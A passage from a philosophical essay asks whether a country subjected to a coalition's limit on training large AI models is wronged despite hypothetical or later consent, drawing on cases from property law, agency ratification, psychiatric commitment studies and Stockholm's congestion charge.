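Normative consent could therefore matter most where no single project is dangerous but everyone needs a common rule. Suppose the world's specialists can check only 20 large models a year, and ten countries each want to train five. B's five would be safe if the others trained fewer, so B isn't endangering anyone merely by wanting to train them. Somebody has to divide up the 20 checks, and a country that rejected every fair division would be acting much as Joe does when he refuses to help. But several bodies might be able to divide them, and B could reasonably prefer one in which it has a vote. B would be wrong to refuse the coalition's scheme only if no other scheme were workable, and even then the coalition would need a separate justification for enforcing it.

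## Whether someone who would have agreed is still wronged

Suppose the coalition has been right about country B all along. It announced its limit on training without asking, but B would have agreed under fair conditions, and the limit is good for B. If B protests anyway, the coalition can reply with a short argument:

1. B would have agreed to the limit if the coalition had asked.
2. The limit leaves B better off.
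3. Nobody can complain about something that she would have agreed to and that leaves her better off.
4. So B has nothing to complain about.

We can grant the first premise here, since there are serious problems with the other two.

### Is B better off?

By the coalition's figures, the limit costs B 2% of its future wealth and cuts the risk of losing everything from 4% to 1%. In 96 out of 100 histories matching those figures, no catastrophe would have happened even without the limit, so B ends up 2% poorer. The limit saves B in three of the other four and fails to prevent the catastrophe in one. So even if the coalition's figures are exactly right, the limit will most likely leave B slightly worse off than it would have been without it.

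This is not an objection to having the limit, since buying fire insurance can be wise even though it leaves most buyers poorer. But this does mean that the second premise is true of B's prospects and probably false of the actual outcome. If no catastrophe happens, nobody will be able to tell B whether the limit prevented one.

A person may have a complaint about an act that clearly left them better off. In a 1999 article on procreation and harm, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who wants to give gold to people on a neighbouring island, who are already well off and whom he can't contact. He drops ingots worth $5 million each from a plane, taking care not to hit anyone, but one breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps the gold and is better off overall, but Shiffrin still thinks the rich man must answer for the injury.

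Shiffrin contrasts this with a rescuer who breaks an unconscious person's arm while saving her from something worse. She thinks we may harm someone without her consent to prevent a greater harm to her, but not to give her a "pure benefit", meaning a good that doesn't also prevent or remove a harm.

Preventing a catastrophe looks much more like the rescue. B mostly gives up extra wealth, which is a pure benefit unless the larger models would have done something like cure a disease. So Shiffrin's distinction may count against the developers whom the coalition wants to stop, because a company that risks a catastrophe on the grounds that its model will make everyone richer is rather like the man dropping gold.

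But the rescuer knows the person in front of her is in danger, whereas the limit saves B in only three histories out of 100. She also breaks the arm of the person she saves, while the coalition burdens B partly to protect itself. Shiffrin's distinction supports the limit only to the extent that the limit protects B.

### A nap in someone else's bed

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that a person can have a complaint without suffering any loss. He imagines letting himself into a stranger's home while she is out and napping in her bed. He brings his own bedding, damages nothing and leaves no trace, so she never finds out. He has wronged her without harming her, because she is entitled to decide who uses her home.

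Ripstein argues against Mill's harm principle, under which society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. A defender of Mill could reply that if the law allowed such naps, homeowners would live in fear of them, so banning them does prevent harm. That might justify the ban, but it doesn't explain what this owner could object to, since she was never afraid and lost nothing.

Courts have long recognised wrongs of this kind. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a collection of legal cases, includes *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 North Carolina decision. A man went onto another's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, claiming it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes. The trial judge thought this was not a trespass, but the appeal court held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass, and that the damage affects only how much the trespasser must pay.

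Under England's Theft Act 1968, taking something is not dishonest if the taker believes that the owner would have consented had she known the circumstances. Hypothetical consent therefore affects how we judge the taker and may save him from a conviction for theft, but it doesn't mean he had permission.

The law does not always protect people from harmless intrusions. *Property and Projection*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, describes two American cases in which owners objected to people projecting images onto their buildings. Both courts refused to help, because light is intangible and the projections had caused no economic harm to the property. The coalition might add that it never sets foot in B. But it announces what B's engineers may do with their own machines, and in this it resembles the man with the surveyor, who behaved as if someone else's land were his to measure.

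### Why asking matters

The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil describes a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked but resents finding that someone has taken it without asking. If the coalition's third premise were true, the colleague would have no good reason to be resentful.

Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, offers a better explanation. Carla wants to borrow a book that Dan's mother gave him. Suppose Dan has locks and alarms that let him decide whether she can get at it, and can also release her from her duty not to take it just by privately willing it. He then controls both what happens to the book and whether Carla wrongs him by taking it. Healey thinks it still matters that she asks. By asking, she lets his answer guide what she does, and both of them know it. Healey thinks this shared understanding is part of what makes their relationship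 good, not just a way of protecting the book.

Accurately predicting that someone would consent is no substitute for their consent. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, describes a case where a hurricane threatens the porch of a man who is abroad. His neighbour Katya can save it only by going onto his property, and she infers that he would want her to. Renzo thinks that she should save the porch, but that she does not act with the owner's consent. She would have made the same inference if the owner had decided on a whim to refuse, so her conduct depends on what owners generally want and not on what this owner has decided.

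The same test applies to the coalition. If it would have acted the same way had B privately decided against the limit, then B's will played no part in what it did, however accurate its prediction was. Renzo adds that we should respect people's decisions even where guessing would match their wishes more often in the long run.

Renzo goes further in a case where consent does exist. A father sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. He silently decides to let his son have it, to save him from becoming a thief. Renzo counts this as consent but calls it "defective", because the son paid no attention to what his father wanted. The son may still owe an apology, compensation or at least an explanation, even if he needed the money to prevent a tragedy. Renzo doesn't think the father can demand any of this, since he has given up his claim. B hasn't given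 up any claim, because the coalition relies only on what B would have decided.

This reasoning may hold for books and porches without extending to a missed opportunity to ask a government. Healey argues mainly about friends and sexual partners, and says his argument may fit arm's-length economic dealings less well.

### Four complaints

B may be objecting to the rule itself, to not having been asked, to who imposed the rule, or to having no way to contest or leave it. The coalition's argument adequately addresses only the first complaint. If B would have agreed to this exact limit, and the limit fits its deep commitments (the value Enoch calls nonalienation), B can hardly say it is too strict.

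The complaint about not having been asked depends on whether asking was possible. For example, *Borrowing Tefillin*, a guide to Jewish law, discusses tefillin, the small leather boxes holding verses of scripture that observant Jews wear for prayer. It says a person may use someone else's without permission under certain conditions, but should ask the owner if possible.

The coalition might say that asking was possible but dangerous, because B's companies would have rushed to train large models before the limit began. That would be a decent reason for not giving notice, but not for failing to ask on the day after the announcement.

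B may also have no objection to the limit itself but still object to the coalition setting it. If the coalition's leading member ruled B as a colony until 1960, another foreign order restricting what B's people may build would have a meaning that the same order from a neutral body would not. Knowing what B would have decided also does not give the coalition the authority to make the final decision.

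Hypothetical consent is least convincing as a reply to the complaint that B has no way out. People who actually give permission can usually withdraw it, and countries often negotiate an exit clause before signing a treaty. If the coalition treats B's imagined agreement as permanent, B gets less than it would have if it had really agreed.

Any of these complaints can exist without the others. If a body in which B had a vote imposed the same limit overnight and allowed appeals, B could complain only that nobody had asked it. If the coalition asked for B's views, listened and then imposed the limit permanently, B could no longer make that complaint, but it could still object that the coalition had no right to decide and that there was no way out.

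### The cabin in the storm

B may have a complaint against the coalition even if the coalition was right to act. In a 1978 essay on euthanasia, the philosopher Joel Feinberg describes a hiker who is caught in a blizzard and finds a locked cabin. He breaks a window, stays for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Nobody thinks the hiker should have frozen to death outside, but Feinberg expects almost everyone to agree that he owes the owner compensation.

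Philosophers disagree about why the hiker owes the cabin's owner compensation. Feinberg thinks that the owner's right still applied during the storm, and that the hiker owes compensation because he acted against it, even though he had good enough reason to. Others say that property rights contain an exception for emergencies, so the hiker did nothing against the owner's right. They think he should pay because it would be unfair to make a stranger bear the cost of his bad luck. If they are right, owing someone compensation doesn't prove that anyone was wronged. The cabin case therefore supports B's claim to compensation better than it supports the claim that the coalition wronged B.

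The Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A crew had prudently kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The shipowner had to pay $500. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility also leave open the possibility that a state that successfully pleads necessity must compensate another state for its material losses.

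The cabin example also shows that people agree to things on certain terms, which the coalition's first premise leaves out. If the hiker had reached the owner by telephone, the owner would probably have said something like "Of course, go in, but you'll have to replace the window." A coalition that relies on what B would have agreed to should also give B whatever B would have asked for in return.

### Can anyone wrong a state?

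These complaints depend on personal attachments, such as those to one's own bed or a book from one's mother, so a state may not be able to have them. Healey notes that the interests behind consent may be different for collective agents than for individuals.

In law, at least, a state can be wronged without suffering a loss. In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes and cut loose 22 mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the explosions, because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court also held unanimously that the minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty. Albania got no money for this, only the court's declaration that Britain had acted unlawfully.

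So a state may endanger others and still have a valid complaint about what they do in response. The case doesn't show that a state still has a complaint if it would have agreed, since Albania had refused. It also leaves open who in Albania had a *moral* complaint, because the country was a communist dictatorship and neither its government nor the British gave its people any say over the channel.

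Wronging a state most plausibly matters morally because of the people in it. If B is a democracy, the coalition bypassed a decision that B's citizens were entitled to make together, so each of them shares in the complaint. If B is a dictatorship, the coalition took the decision from a ruler who may have had no right to it either. Its citizens can't complain of losing a say they didn't have, but the coalition hasn't given them one, and they now live under two powers they can't vote out.

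Even if B's ministers would have agreed to the limit, an engineer who loses her career because of it may have a complaint of her own.

### The case for no complaint

A defender of the coalition may argue that B was not wronged at all. Suppose a passer-by grabs a man and pulls him out of the path of a lorry. The man would have agreed to this, and it saved his life. If he complained about being grabbed, we would think he had misunderstood what happened. People have rights over their bodies and decisions so that they can live their own lives, and no sensible version of those rights protects them from being saved. Likewise, if B would have agreed to the limit, then B does not want a right to be left in danger. On this view, B never had a right that the coalition could infringe, so the coalition has nothing to make up for.

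Counting every harmless intrusion as a wrong also has absurd results. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2018) considers whether accidentally flicking someone's hand with a stone infringes her self-ownership. If it does, nobody could exercise their own rights without violating somebody else's. The defender can even claim that B owes the coalition money. *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, a philosophical paper, proposes that an unjust intruder owes whoever enforces rights against him the reasonable cost of doing so, which might apply to B if its training runs unjustly threatened other countries.

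This argument is convincing in the lorry case, where the danger is certain, nobody has time to ask, and the passer-by lets go a second later. But the coalition's limit goes on for years, and on the coalition's own figures B needed no rescue in 96 histories out of 100. The argument also confuses two rights, since B may have no right to be left in danger and still have a right to be asked how to deal with it. And a stone flicked by accident is a side effect of someone going about her own business, whereas the coalition aimed its limit at B.

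Failing to ask is probably trivial compared with a catastrophe, as the defender could point out, and that is a good reason not to let the failure decide whether to have the limit. But it doesn't justify ignoring the failure afterwards, when the coalition could easily put it right.

### What the coalition would owe

The coalition owes B at least an explanation, which is the mildest duty on Renzo's list. It should explain why it didn't ask and why it thinks the limit is necessary. If it says only that the danger was serious, it answers a complaint about the rule but ignores the other complaints.

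Compensation is harder to settle, because the two sides disagree about whether B has lost anything. If the coalition may deduct the value of B's added safety from what it pays, it owes nothing by its own estimate of the risk and nearly the whole cost by B's estimate. It could pay 0.45 points, which is B's expected loss if both estimates get equal weight, and promise more if later research favours B's estimate. This would also give the coalition a reason not to exaggerate the danger.

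How much compensation B can claim depends on how much it contributed to the danger. The cabin owner had nothing to do with the storm. But if B's planned models were the main threat to everyone else, B resembles a drunk man whose friends have taken his car keys, and they don't owe him his taxi fare. An engineer who only worked on safe models may deserve help even if her government doesn't, so some of the money should go to the people who bear the losses.

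Money won't resolve B's complaints about who imposed the limit and the lack of any way out. To address those, B needs to be able to present new evidence, get a reasoned answer by a fixed date from people who did not set the limit, and have the limit changed if it wins. It should also have a share in setting the next limit. B may later decide to drop its complaint about the past, but the coalition can't make that decision for it.

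The need for revision grows with time. Feinberg's hiker may stay in the cabin while the storm lasts, but he can't justify staying for months after it ends by offering to pay for any more furniture he burns.

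## Whether later consent can justify an earlier act

Suppose country B does drop its complaint. It protests against the coalition's limit on training for three years, but then its parliament looks at the evidence again and votes to join the scheme, and B takes a seat on the body that sets the next limit. Assume that nobody pressed B into this. The coalition's ministers will probably say that B has now shown they were right to act. They may also say that B has consented, although its consent came three years after the act it is supposed to justify.

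### The parent's wager

The modern debate began with paternalism, which means interfering with people's liberty for their own good. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about hypothetical contracts) asked what entitles parents to overrule their children. Young children judge their own interests badly, so parents may restrict them and sometimes must. But Dworkin thought this power had a moral limit, because parents are betting that the child will eventually see that they were right. He called this "future-oriented consent", which depends on what the child will come to welcome, not what the child welcomes now.

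In this passage, parents already have the power because children need protecting, and the child's later view only limits it. Dworkin did not extend the idea to adults. He distrusted the claim that when we overrule an adult we only do what she would do if she were fully rational. For adults he relied mainly on hypothetical consent, turning to restrictions that rational people would accept in advance as a sort of insurance.

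Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, noted that Dworkin had not pursued his own suggestion, and she made actual consent the foundation of her theory. As Van De Veer (1979) describes it in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, her condition is that the person explicitly consented beforehand, explicitly consents afterwards, or is afterwards disposed to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information. The last alternative is subsequent hypothetical consent, because someone who would agree if asked has not actually agreed.

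Both authors wrote about acts that benefit the person they restrict. The coalition acts largely to protect itself, and B is not a child whose judgement is still developing. To rely on B's vote, the coalition needs a more general argument that later consent works the same way as prior consent. Chwang (2009) offers one in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. He argues that each objection to later consent applies equally to prior consent, which everyone accepts.

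### Why gratitude is not consent

In one of Van De Veer's examples, a gang knocks out a traveller before he can board a plane, and the plane later explodes, killing everyone on board. The traveller is very glad that he missed the flight, but the gang still assaulted him. Van De Veer used this example to argue against subsequent consent. Chwang replies that the traveller never consented, even afterwards. The traveller can be glad about the outcome while still believing that the gang acted wrongly and demanding compensation.

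Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, makes the same point with an example about marriage. He imagines that his wife leaves him for another man, and that he later marries someone he loves more and comes to think his first wife did him a favour. But if the division of their property depended on whether he had agreed to the separation, she couldn't claim that he had.

People can also consent to something they don't want. Chwang might agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to go to his own favourite. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's article in a dissertation and asked for permission afterwards. Chwang had no desire for the citation, but he didn't mind it and said so.

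Chwang concludes that consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation or redress. Having no opinion is not enough. He leaves open whether consent requires an outward act or only this state of mind, but either way a person can give up a claim after the other party has acted as well as before.

By this test, B's president would be expressing gratitude if she said at the signing ceremony that the limit probably saved the country. B's government would consent in Chwang's sense if it announced that it would seek no redress for the past three years, even if it wasn't grateful.

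However, a person can give up a claim afterwards only if she had one. If she lends a friend money and later cancels the debt, he still owed her the money until then. If she had given him the money as a gift, he would never have owed her anything. Prior consent is like the gift and later consent is like the cancelled loan, but Chwang's account makes them look too similar.

Sun (2025) raises a similar difficulty in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* A patient needs surgery on a broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. His surgeon, who is very good at predicting which results people will like, does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient wakes up, loves his new nose and decides not to press charges. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him. In another version, the patient is upset when he wakes but no longer minds after a few years. Sun objects that on Chwang's view the surgeon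 would then have done nothing wrong.

Chwang could say that a patient whose anger fades has not decided to give up a claim. That reply would not cover the happy patient if he thought the matter over and deliberately let the surgeon off. Sun writes about what others may do to our bodies and accepts that different rules may apply to property, so her example doesn't settle what a country can waive. But the difference between a gift and a cancelled loan doesn't depend on whether bodies are involved.

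### A right already violated

Van De Veer argued that people have a right until they give it up. If B had a right to be asked when the coalition acted, a vote three years later comes too late to remove it. As Chwang reports, Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" that later consent could remove an earlier right, and he wondered whether defenders of the idea had to accept that a cause can come after its effect.

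Tziporah Kasachkoff argued that an owner's later approval of a theft can't turn it into borrowing. Gunderson (2008) accepts her argument in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* and adds that, in practice, a right to refuse protects people because others know in advance what they may not do. If others could act first and wait to see whether the person consented, the right would give people little protection.

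Chwang compares later consent to the repayment of a bank loan. A bank may lend him money today because he will later repay it with interest. Similarly, he suggests, Mill's public officer may seize the man on the unsafe bridge because the man will later consent. But the bank lends because it *expects* repayment, so the loan would still have been sensible if lightning killed the borrower a week later. Chwang concedes in a note that we can also describe the loan as justified by the bank's expectation.

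The note reflects a distinction Chwang uses throughout, between judging an act by the actual facts and judging it by what the person acting could reasonably expect. Someone who saves a drowning child who grows up to be another Hitler may have acted wrongly by the first standard, but acted rightly by the second. Chwang takes no side, but he admits that by the second standard, strictly speaking, "consent conveys no power at all", because the justified expectation of consent is what makes the act right.

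This admission seriously weakens his argument. If the coalition's act was justified by its expectation, when it acted, that B would later consent, then B's actual vote three years later adds nothing to the justification. Relying on that expectation is also much like relying on presumed consent, which the coalition can't do because it was able to ask B. If we judge the act by what actually happened instead, B's vote does matter, but we still need to explain how it could remove a right that B had already exercised by refusing.

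Chwang would reply that expectations matter for prior consent as well, since a surgeon can only act on her evidence that the patient agreed. That is true, but her evidence concerns a decision she believes the patient has already made. When the coalition acted, B's only decision had been to refuse. Van De Veer's objection therefore seems to defeat the claim that later consent makes the earlier act permissible. But B can still use later consent to release the coalition from what it owes.

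### Consent that never comes

A person might also die before she can consent. Van De Veer mentioned being struck by lightning or hit by a car. It would be odd if a rescuer's act were permissible only because the person he rescued lived long enough to consent to it.

Chwang replies that luck affects prior consent too. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, but meddlers convince the surgeon that the patient agreed. The surgeon operates without consent if judged by the facts, but does nothing wrong if judged by what the surgeon reasonably expected. Someone who reasonably expected later consent is in the same position if lightning prevents it. Chwang objects that critics judge prior consent by expectations but later consent by the facts.

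He is right about luck, but this reply doesn't answer an objection from Husak. A father won't let his four-year-old son Billy have ice cream until he eats his vegetables. Billy may never come to approve, because a bus kills him or he grows up stubborn or stupid. Husak thinks the father is right in any case, because the interference is minor, health is obviously valuable, the method is likely to work, Billy can't judge the matter well, and the man is his father. Billy's later opinion changes none of this. It also can't help the father decide at dinner, since he would have to wait twenty years to learn whether he may withhold the ice cream.

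The coalition does badly on Husak's list whether or not B joins. Its limit is not a minor interference, B is a competent government, and nobody has made the coalition B's guardian. (Husak himself is unsure how much the guardian's role matters.)

Even if later consent could make an act permissible, anyone who relied on it when they could have asked first would deserve blame. A doctor who operates on a conscious patient without asking, confident that he will agree afterwards, risks treating him as someone whose decisions don't count. If he does agree, the doctor has been lucky, like a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. Chwang's deceived surgeon is different because she believed her patient had already agreed.

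Relying on later consent gets riskier as a rule affects more countries. If ten countries each had a 90% chance of accepting the rule later, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would accept it would be about 35%.

### Changing one's mind again

Kasachkoff asked what we should say about a person who comes to be grateful for an interference and later regrets it. Similarly, B's next government could leave the scheme, and the one after that could rejoin. If joining made the coalition's original act permissible, leaving would presumably make it wrong again, so whether the act was permissible would change each time B left or rejoined.

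Chwang points out that people also change their minds before an act. He gives reasons to doubt that the last answer before the act should count. A person may refuse while sober and agree a day later while drunk. Someone who switched between yes and no one second before the act, then half a second before, then a quarter, and so on, would have no last answer. Chwang reports Joel Feinberg's view that the most voluntary decision should count, and perhaps the earlier one if two are equally voluntary.

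John Davis, whose brief defence of subsequent consent Chwang mentions, has a different solution. He denies that respecting people's autonomy always means respecting what they want now. Someone with two conflicting preferences may also have a third preference about which of the two to satisfy, and Davis thinks we should follow the third, no matter when she has it. For example, a woman who expects to develop dementia may want her present wishes to prevail over her future ones, and a boy may grow up to think that his parents should have ignored what he wanted when he was six.

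This works well for the boy because he has become more competent, but B was already competent when it refused. If B later changes its mind because of new research, its government may well think that joining is now right but that refusing was right on the old evidence. B's third preference would then support its earlier refusal.

Chwang is correct that prior consent raises the same puzzle, but prior consent has a deadline for withdrawal. A patient can no longer withdraw her permission once the surgeon has finished operating. Later consent has no such deadline, so anyone defending it has to invent one.

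Chwang's hardest case is a man who has sex with women who refuse, because he reliably expects them to consent afterwards. Chwang is prepared to accept that this is rape, because in sexual matters a refusal at the time outweighs consent at other times. He would give less protection to a man who agrees to sell his Beatles albums for $50 and changes his mind the next day. But he also suggests that the man in the first case was arguably permitted to proceed if the woman never welcomed the sex but did not mind it afterwards. This is very hard to believe, and is good reason to doubt that consent consists only of not minding.

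B's control of its own technology is less intimate than sex and more important than a record collection. Chwang gives no method for placing it between them. He also accepts that later consent cannot justify an act if the intervener brainwashed the person into giving it.

### Ratification in agency law

The law sometimes does let approval work backwards. An agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). If the agent exceeds her authority, the principal can adopt what she did, and lawyers call this ratification. (A state that ratifies a treaty does something different, since it agrees to be bound in future.)

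Suppose a museum allows its buyer to spend up to $50,000, and she signs a contract in the museum's name for an $80,000 painting. The seller knows about the limit, so the museum can refuse to pay. If the trustees approve the purchase a month later, they bind the museum as if the buyer had had authority when she signed. DeMott describes this effect in *Ratification*. Under the Georgia Code's *Ratification Relates Back to Agent's Act* (2020), the approval can be express or implied from the principal's acts or silence. Nobody can revoke it, so the principal decides only once, and Georgia avoids Kasachkoff's problem.

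The principal must also know what she is approving. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, an instruction from an American federal appeals court, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant events. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* describes a similar rule for agents who act disloyally. If such an agent discloses everything that matters and the principal then knowingly assents without coercion, the assent in effect cleanses the act.

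By this standard, B's vote would cover only what B knew. If the coalition's own laboratories had secretly trained models above the limit in the second year, B could hardly have approved of that by joining in the third. The same would be true if the coalition had cut its estimate of the risk from 4% to 1% without telling B.

After ratification, the law treats the contract as though the buyer had authority when she signed it, even though she did not. It does so partly to give the seller certainty about his legal position. In UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2*, part of a set of principles for international contracts, the rules on agents' authority cover only dealings with the outside party. They do not cover what the principal and agent owe each other, which is the kind of question that B raises about the coalition.

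The coalition also never claimed to be acting for B. The American Law Institute reports a case in which the plaintiff argued that the five defendants had ratified the sending of an unlawful advertising text by a company that was not a party to the suit. The court held that they couldn't have, because the company was not their agent. The museum's buyer acted in the museum's name, whereas the coalition acted in its own name and against B's wishes.

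The doctrine fits better if B's trade minister accepted the limit in the first year without asking parliament. Parliament could then adopt his decision and treat it as valid from the day he signed, though other people's claims might survive. A Guam statute, *18 GCA § 20210*, provides that nobody can retroactively validate an unauthorised act to the prejudice of third persons without their consent. If an engineer in B had acquired a claim to compensation during those three years, a similar rule would prevent parliament's ratification from removing that claim without the engineer's consent.

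### What B's decision to join could do

B's vote did not make the limit permissible when the coalition imposed it, for the reasons that Van De Veer and Kasachkoff gave. If the limit was permissible three years ago, that was because of the danger, the available alternatives and what the coalition knew then. All of these would have been the same if B had voted to stay out.

B's vote might instead cancel its complaint, which is the most that Chwang's idea of giving up a claim can support. But joining isn't enough. B may have joined to get a seat on the body that sets the next limit, while still expecting compensation for the years when it had no seat. To give up its claims, B has to know what they are and say that it gives them up, though states can sometimes lose claims less explicitly under rules specific to states. Even a clear statement covers only the claims that belong to B. The engineer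 who lost her career may still feel that the coalition owes her an explanation, and her government's signature doesn't show that she has stopped minding.

If B forgives the coalition, it gives up its resentment but also implies that there was something to resent, so its forgiveness doesn't prove that the limit was permissible. Chwang suspects that a person can't forgive her brother for betraying her and also sue him, though he admits that this intuition is weak. It does seem possible to forgive someone and still want the money back. A person might also drop a claim without forgiving anyone if the lawyers cost too much. A state may not be able to forgive at all, although its leaders can accept an apology on its behalf and its citizens can stop being angry.

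B's vote could also be evidence that the limit was a good idea. This evidence is weaker the more likely B would have been to join even if the limit had been a bad idea. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the limit is worthwhile, and that B would join with a probability of 60% if it is and 20% if it isn't. When B joins, she should raise her estimate to 75%. But if B had a 50% chance of joining even if the limit weren't worthwhile, her estimate should rise only to about 55%.

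The facts may also have changed over the three years. If researchers discovered a new danger in the second year, B's vote in the third is weak evidence of whether the coalition had good enough reasons at the start. Even excellent evidence that the limit was worth having would not show that the coalition had a right to impose it.

B's vote works best as authorisation for the limit from now on. This doesn't require consent to work backwards, because B's agreement is ordinary prior consent to the limit's future enforcement. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* describes the reverse case. If someone pulls a man off an unsafe bridge and the man then condemns the interference, his objection doesn't make the first interference wrong, but it does make any further interference wrong.

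The coalition's authority over B extends only as far as B's agreement. If B accepted the present limit and a procedure for changing it, the coalition can't lower the limit without following that procedure. If B kept a right to leave after a year's notice, the coalition needs B's agreement again once the notice runs out. The vote also doesn't allow the coalition to penalise a company in B for a model it trained during the three years when B had agreed to nothing.

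## How often people come to accept what was imposed on them

A coalition that imposes its limit now and counts on country B to accept it later is making a prediction. There is no record of how often countries come to accept limits on AI training, but psychiatrists and city governments have made similar predictions, and researchers have later asked the people affected whether they accepted what was imposed on them.

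### Psychiatric patients

Psychiatrists who commit a patient to hospital against her will often expect her to see later that she needed it. One of them, Alan Stone, called this the "thank you" theory. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, tested it on 433 patients at two American hospitals, about a third of them involuntary. They interviewed each patient within two days of admission, and 270 of them again some weeks after discharge.

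Of the 64 patients who said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) later said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who said at admission that they did need it later changed their minds. If patients had been answering carelessly, more of the larger group would have changed their answers, so the shift looks real.

The theory that patients will later agree they needed hospital does worse with those committed against their will, the patients it is meant for. About two-fifths of the patients who denied needing hospital had gone in voluntarily anyway. Among those in this group whom doctors had committed, 61% still thought afterwards that they hadn't needed it.

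Gratitude was even rarer. The patients' views of how much others had coerced them, and how fairly, hardly changed between the two interviews, even though many came to think they had needed treatment. Gardner and colleagues cite the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who held that later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal but may show that doctors were right not to give that refusal too much weight.

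In a later, larger study, researchers in 11 European countries recruited 2,326 involuntary patients between 2003 and 2005, during their first week in hospital, and later asked them whether their admission had been right, on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Among those who answered, 55% gave a score above 5 after one month and 63% did after three months, when about another 11% chose the midpoint of 5. The share above 5 ranged from 46% in Sweden to 86% in Italy, and differences in diagnosis and symptoms didn't explain the gap.

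At 22 hospitals in England, 40% of the patients researchers reached a year after their involuntary admission thought it had been justified. Among the English patients in the European project, 54% gave a favourable answer after three months. The two groups and the questions differed, so the lower figure doesn't prove that approval fades, but it is a reason not to assume that approval keeps growing.

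How doctors treat patients seems to affect whether those patients later approve of their admission. In the English study, patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to call the admission justified a year later. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers 10 European countries and probably many of the same patients as the European project. It reports that 58% of those who received medication by force later approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the rest. Forced medication may not have caused this difference, since the patients who objected most strongly may also have been the most likely to be medicated by force.

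Patients can also accept that they needed help and still reject what doctors did. Katsakou and colleagues found that some patients believed hospital had averted further harm but thought a shorter, voluntary stay might have been enough. *Coercion in psychiatric care* describes a study in which 51% of committed patients said at follow-up that they had been "violated as a person" during their care. B could likewise come to agree that very large models were dangerous and still think inspections would have dealt with the danger.

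### The Stockholm congestion charge

Stockholm's congestion charge is a well-known case of a public that came to accept a rule it had opposed. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, recounts that the city's Social Democratic mayor promised before the 2002 election that there would be no road tolls. That promise was broken after the Green Party demanded and got a trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government.

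From January to July 2006, drivers in Stockholm paid a charge to cross the boundary of the inner city on weekdays. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%. In September, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and by 2011 about 70% supported it.

The size of the change depends on the starting point. Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) puts support just before the trial at 43%, while KTH Royal Institute of Technology's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging* (2014) puts it at 30%. In TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*, Eliasson says that 34% expected to vote for a permanent charge. A rise to 53% is modest from 43% but large from 30%. Support before the trial was also unusually low. It had fallen significantly between 2004 and 2005, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016), so part of the later rise may have been a recovery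 from the quarrel over how the charge came about.

The referendum is better evidence than most opinion polls because the city had stopped the charge seven weeks earlier. Voters had lived with and without the charge, had seen the traffic come back, and could end the charge permanently. The coalition does not offer B a similar period without the rules.

Eliasson compared six surveys from 2004 to 2011, each with at least 1,600 responses, and found that changes in people's beliefs about whether the charge worked explain only a small part of the rise in support. At any given time, people who believed that the charge reduced congestion were more likely to support it. But beliefs about its effects changed little over the years, while support rose considerably in every group. People also failed to notice much of their own change of mind. When researchers asked them how their attitudes had changed,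 their answers accounted for less than half of the shift the surveys had recorded. A minister in B who says in the third year that he never much minded the limit may therefore sincerely believe this and be wrong.

The 53% also excludes voters in the surrounding municipalities. Some of these municipalities held their own votes, which had no legal force, and a majority of all votes combined opposed the charge. This total exaggerates the opposition, because among the surrounding municipalities, only those where most people opposed the charge held votes. Still, B is in much the same position as those municipalities, since its vote doesn't bind the coalition.

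People who come to approve of a rule also won't necessarily approve of its next version. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support in Stockholm and Gothenburg rose after the charges began but declined slightly after the two systems were revised. Even if B came to accept the present limit, the coalition couldn't assume B would accept a lower one.

Davis (2024), in *Change in support before and after implementation of controversial measures*, concludes that support for disputed transport policies often increases once they are in force. But such studies can only follow policies that governments introduced. Edinburgh voted on its congestion charge before it was due to start, and a clear majority rejected it, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*. People there might have come to like it too, but nobody can tell. If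 governments drop the most unpopular proposals, later acceptance will look more common than it would if every proposal took effect.

### Smoking bans and imagined taxes

Public opinion on smoking bans changed in a similar way in several countries. In *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (2025), Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm used almost 50,000 responses to EU surveys from 2005 and 2006 about bans on smoking in indoor workplaces. They compared countries that had introduced a ban with countries that had not, which helps to separate the effect of a ban from a general European turn against smoking. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (2025), opposition was stronger where a government planned a ban for the coming year, but it dropped considerably in countries such as Belgium and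 Scotland once the ban was in place.

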